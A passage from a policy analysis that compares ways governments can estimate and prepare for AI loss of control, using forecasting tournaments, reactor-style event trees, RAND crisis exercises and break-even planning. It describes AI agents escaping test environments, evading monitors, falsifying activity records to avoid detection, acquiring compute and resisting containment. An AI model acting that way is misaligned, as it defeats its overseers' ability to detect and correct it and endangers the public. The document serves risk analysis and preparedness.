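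Researchers have mostly tested a different technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks where the evidence conflicts with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The technique is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

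*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a trial with 50 British analysts, half of whom used the technique. Those who did were less consistent in their reasoning and no more accurate. The analysts estimated the probability that a man belonged to each of four tribes, so their estimates should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 154% without the technique and 177% with it, though the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers scaled each analyst's estimates to total 100% and averaged all 50 sets, the error fell by 61%.

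In their own experiment with 161 university students and staff, Dhami and colleagues found that swapping the standard grid's rows and columns reduced confirmation bias, but using the grid unchanged did not. They also tested 62 Dutch military analysts, most of whom didn't show the bias in the first place.

Writing scenarios may even do harm. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who developed scenarios made less accurate predictions. Defenders reply that agencies use scenarios to outline possible futures, not to predict which one will happen. That is fair as long as nobody infers a probability from the scenario, which is hard to prevent. In another experiment, students' estimates of the chance of terrorism by al-Qaeda and by anyone else added up to 2.4 times the estimate students gave for terrorism overall. An agency that described five ways control could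 be lost might likewise come to think loss of control much more likely without learning anything new.

None of these trials tested high-impact, low-probability analysis. The case for using it on loss of control rests on its logic and its users' experience, so an agency should treat the resulting paper as a list of things to investigate.

### Expert forecasts and tournaments

Researchers can also ask experts directly for probabilities. In a formal elicitation, experts usually answer separately at first, so that the most senior person can't sway the rest, and then revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds and found limited optimism. Such a study records informed opinion, which can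 be wrong even when the experts agree.

Some elicitations test the experts too. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts also answer questions whose answers the organisers know, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight. Engineers have used it for reactor accidents and volcanologists for eruptions. For loss of control, the test questions could be about things researchers will soon know, such as how often a new model exceeds its permissions in 1,000 test runs.

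Forecasting tournaments extend this idea by scoring each forecaster over many questions. The US intelligence community's research agency sponsored a series of tournaments between 2011 and 2015, which identified the unusually accurate amateurs now called superforecasters. Most questions concerned ordinary political and economic events and had answers within about a year.

The best-known attempt to forecast catastrophes this way is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other subjects. They made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, so for the distant questions the organisers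 rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say. This encourages people to take the question seriously, but it also rewards them for guessing the consensus even if it is wrong.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |

Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. The institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views and gave them weeks to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire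 resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected even a question this good to close only about 5% of the gap.

By 2025 the institute could score some of the short-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The people who did best on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction, so the results give little reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe over the superforecasters' lower ones.

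In the institute's 2026 study, which asked about a much smaller AI disaster, superforecasters gave slightly higher odds than the AI experts did. This suggests that the two groups disagree mostly about how bad an AI disaster could get, which is also what a government most needs to know about loss of control. The participants and questions differ from those of 2022, so the result doesn't prove that the two groups have converged.

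A tournament could be more useful if it covered smaller events. Forecasters could estimate how many companies will report that an agent got outside its test environment in the next six months, or how long staff will take to stop it. This would give analysts the scored record on unfamiliar dangers that they now lack, though it would still provide little evidence about a catastrophe.

### Event trees from reactor safety

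In the early 1970s, engineers had to estimate the chance of a meltdown in large commercial reactors that had never had one, but they had records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed. For the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke possible accidents into steps, estimated the chance of each step and multiplied the estimates. The method is called an event tree because its diagram branches at each step according to whether a safeguard works. DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) includes event trees among its basic techniques for intelligence analysts.

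An event tree for loss of control might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Cases left out of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets out of its test environment during the year | 0.1 | 100 |
| Monitoring misses it | 0.5 | 50 |
| The agent obtains computing power elsewhere | 0.2 | 10 |
| Attempts to contain it fail | 0.1 | 1 |

The chance of the whole sequence in any one year is

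*0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000*

Each number has to take account of what has already gone wrong. Suppose the agent escapes notice by falsifying its activity records, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do in July 2026. Staff who finally discover the problem may then not know which machines to disconnect, so the failure that hid the problem has also weakened containment. If that raises the last factor to 0.5, the result is

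*0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200*

The danger is five times as great, even though the agent's abilities have not changed. Reactor engineers learned about shared failures from an accident. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the cables, and the fire disabled several separate safety systems at once.

Small errors also compound. If each of the four numbers in the first calculation could be double or half the value used, the answer could be anywhere from about 1 in 63 to 1 in 16,000.

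The nuclear record is a good reason to distrust the totals. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had five meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or one every 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is a little unfair because the study examined two American plants, and Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different. But the three Fukushima meltdowns had a single cause, a tsunami that flooded the backup generators. An official review in 1978 had already concluded that the method was sound but that the study greatly understated its uncertainty.

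Event trees have done better at finding weak points. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important dangers, and both contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In the AI example, halving the chance that monitoring misses an escape would halve the total risk. If one failure can defeat both monitoring and containment, a separate set of records that agents can't alter might reduce the risk even more.

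The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has applied a similar method to AI. He multiplied six estimates to reach about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and later raised this to more than 10%. Critics objected that long chains push the answer down, because people underestimate how much each step raises the probability of the next. Raising all six estimates from 80% to 90% roughly doubles the result, from 26% to 53%. Listing many alternative routes pushes the answer up, as the students' estimates of terrorism show. An analyst can therefore get a low or a high figure for the same danger, without meaning to, depending on how they divide it up.

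Two further problems are specific to AI. If engineers close one branch, an agent may switch to another, and there are few failure rates to put into the tree. Testers can measure some rates, for example by having one model try to sneak harmful actions past a monitor and counting how many get through, but these could change with the next model. The method doesn't work for a gradual handover of decisions, which has no distinct steps.

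### Crisis exercises

In a crisis exercise, people play the officials who would have to respond to an event. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the four times RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. In the scenario, a cyberattack on robots, drones, driverless cars and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles and turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents.

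The players' response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately if it was a rogue AI agent. They could hardly do both, so they looked for "no-regret" measures, which make sense whoever is responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous machines.

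Players in every run wanted to shut down selected systems, but they thought the government had little ability to do so and didn't know which systems were most at risk. In one run, someone pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate a response. Ideas for a counterattack went as far as electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would also destroy a lot of other electronics. Two groups disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to smash suspect machines.

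The Institute for Security and Technology has run two AI exercises. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one held in Washington that April. The scenario started with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. Participants played American agencies and foreign governments. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered them all.

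Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude from the two exercises that there is a real gap in how people understand the consequences of loss of control. They had set out to test whether policymakers knew less about it than researchers did. The exercises were a weak test of that because they had no comparison group, particularly since the organisers already expected the answer.

Exercises are much better at exposing missing equipment and unclear authority, because one good example is enough to show that nobody knows who can order a data centre to disconnect. The American pandemic exercise of 2019 revealed the same kind of confusion about authority a few months before COVID-19. It also showed the usual weakness of exercises, that officials can learn the right lesson and not act on it in time.

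No exercise can show that its scenario is likely. The organisers told RAND's players that AI agents had escaped, so the players didn't have to infer it from the evidence. The sample was also small and specialised. By RAND's count, current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, and analysts filled the rest. They may have overlooked options that a power company's engineers would have thought of immediately. A memorable exercise can also make the danger feel closer than it is.

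### Planning from consequences

Emergency planners often begin with the damage and leave its cause and likelihood for later. They might assume that hospitals lose their computers for two weeks, work out what doctors would need to keep treating patients, and then decide who supplies it and when the plan takes effect. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) recommended a related approach to the US government, drawing on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts routinely prepare for threats whose form and timing they don't know. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely their loss-of-control scenarios are, but recommend emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

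According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Their inclusion doesn't depend on a published probability, but it doesn't mean that China has tested a response.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposals for handling loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report. They found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation among AI companies. They recommend that governments detect emergencies by agreeing on criteria with developers and tracking large computing resources. For escalation, they recommend that companies set and rehearse procedures, that governments consider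 making incident reports compulsory, and that employees have a protected way to raise the alarm. They also recommend that developers prepare containment measures that they can use quickly and adapt.

Ministers can accept most of this without agreeing on how likely loss of control is, but they can't avoid the question completely, because plans cost money. They can make it easier by asking how likely the event would have to be for a plan to pay for itself. Suppose a plan costs £10 million a year and would halve a £5 billion loss. It breaks even at

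*£10 million / £2.5 billion = 0.4% a year, or 1 in 250*

A minister who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 20% would both approve the plan. If the plan also prevented £5 million a year in losses from ordinary cyberattacks, it would break even at a chance of 0.2%.

An offline copy of data can be crucial to recovering from an attack, whoever or whatever caused it. In 2017, malware that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine spread far beyond it and crippled the shipping company Maersk. Maersk was able to rebuild its network partly because a power cut in Ghana had taken one server offline, which preserved a clean copy of essential data. A deliberate offline backup would have been more reliable, and it would work equally well against an AI agent.

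CNAS (2025) argues that uncertainty about AI scenarios calls for better-informed policymakers and a fast response. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, in which case countries will need to absorb them and carry on.

Response plans have limits. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment could fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Models with public weights are even harder to contain because nobody can monitor every copy. After a strict loss of control, a response plan is useless. A detailed plan can also create false comfort, because it looks like preparation even if no one has tested it.

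### How the five compare

| Method | What it needs | What a decision-maker gets | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact, low-probability analysis | A few analysts and technical advice | A possible path, warning signs and ways to interrupt it | A vivid story seems likelier than it is |
| Expert forecasts and tournaments | Many participants, precise questions and time to score them | A range of probabilities, and where experts disagree | A median hides deep disagreement, and short-term skill may not carry over |
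| Event trees | Known steps and a failure rate for each | The weakest safeguard and a rough total | Shared failures and missing branches make the total too low |
| Crisis exercises | A scenario, experienced players and a few hours | Missing powers, equipment and contacts | Players take the scenario's likelihood for granted |
| Planning from consequences | Agreement on what damage to prepare for | A response, a trigger and someone in charge | The plan may be untested or the damage beyond any response |

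Only forecasts and event trees produce a probability, and neither has a good record on extreme events. A minister who must decide this year what to buy will probably learn more from an exercise and a break-even calculation. Intelligence analysts aren't supposed to recommend policy, so they could more naturally produce the account of how control might fail and an event tree that marks which numbers are guesses.

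### Can such methods justify any fear?

Sceptics can object that without base rates an agency could justify being afraid of anything. An analyst could describe in detail how aliens might invade, survey enthusiasts, hold an exercise and ask for a bigger budget. This is a strong objection to using scenarios or exercises as evidence of likelihood, because both assume the event in order to study it.

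The objection is less convincing against methods that divide a danger into parts that someone can check. An event tree for an alien invasion has no evidence at any branch. In the tree for loss of control, the first two steps happened in 2026, when agents got out of a test environment and went unnoticed for days. No system has yet gone on to defeat a determined effort to contain it. A sceptic can reasonably think this last step is very unlikely, but the disagreement is now about one part of the problem, which testers can investigate.

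Tests can also show that a risk is smaller than feared, as tests of embedded chips did shortly before the year 2000. An agency could leave room for the same finding about loss of control by writing down in advance which results would make it lower its estimate, and by applying the same methods to other risks, such as an AI-assisted epidemic. These precautions are still needed when the estimate comes from base rates, because an analyst can change it more than tenfold by choosing when to start counting.

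The objection is hardest to answer when the possible loss is enormous. If the £10 million plan would halve a loss of £5 trillion instead of £5 billion, it breaks even at odds of 1 in 250,000. No forecaster can tell that from 1 in 25 million, so at that scale almost any plan for almost any catastrophe would pass the calculation. Officials would do better to start with measures that pay for themselves against smaller harms, and to fund research on the extreme cases in stages, with each stage's funding depending on the results of the last.
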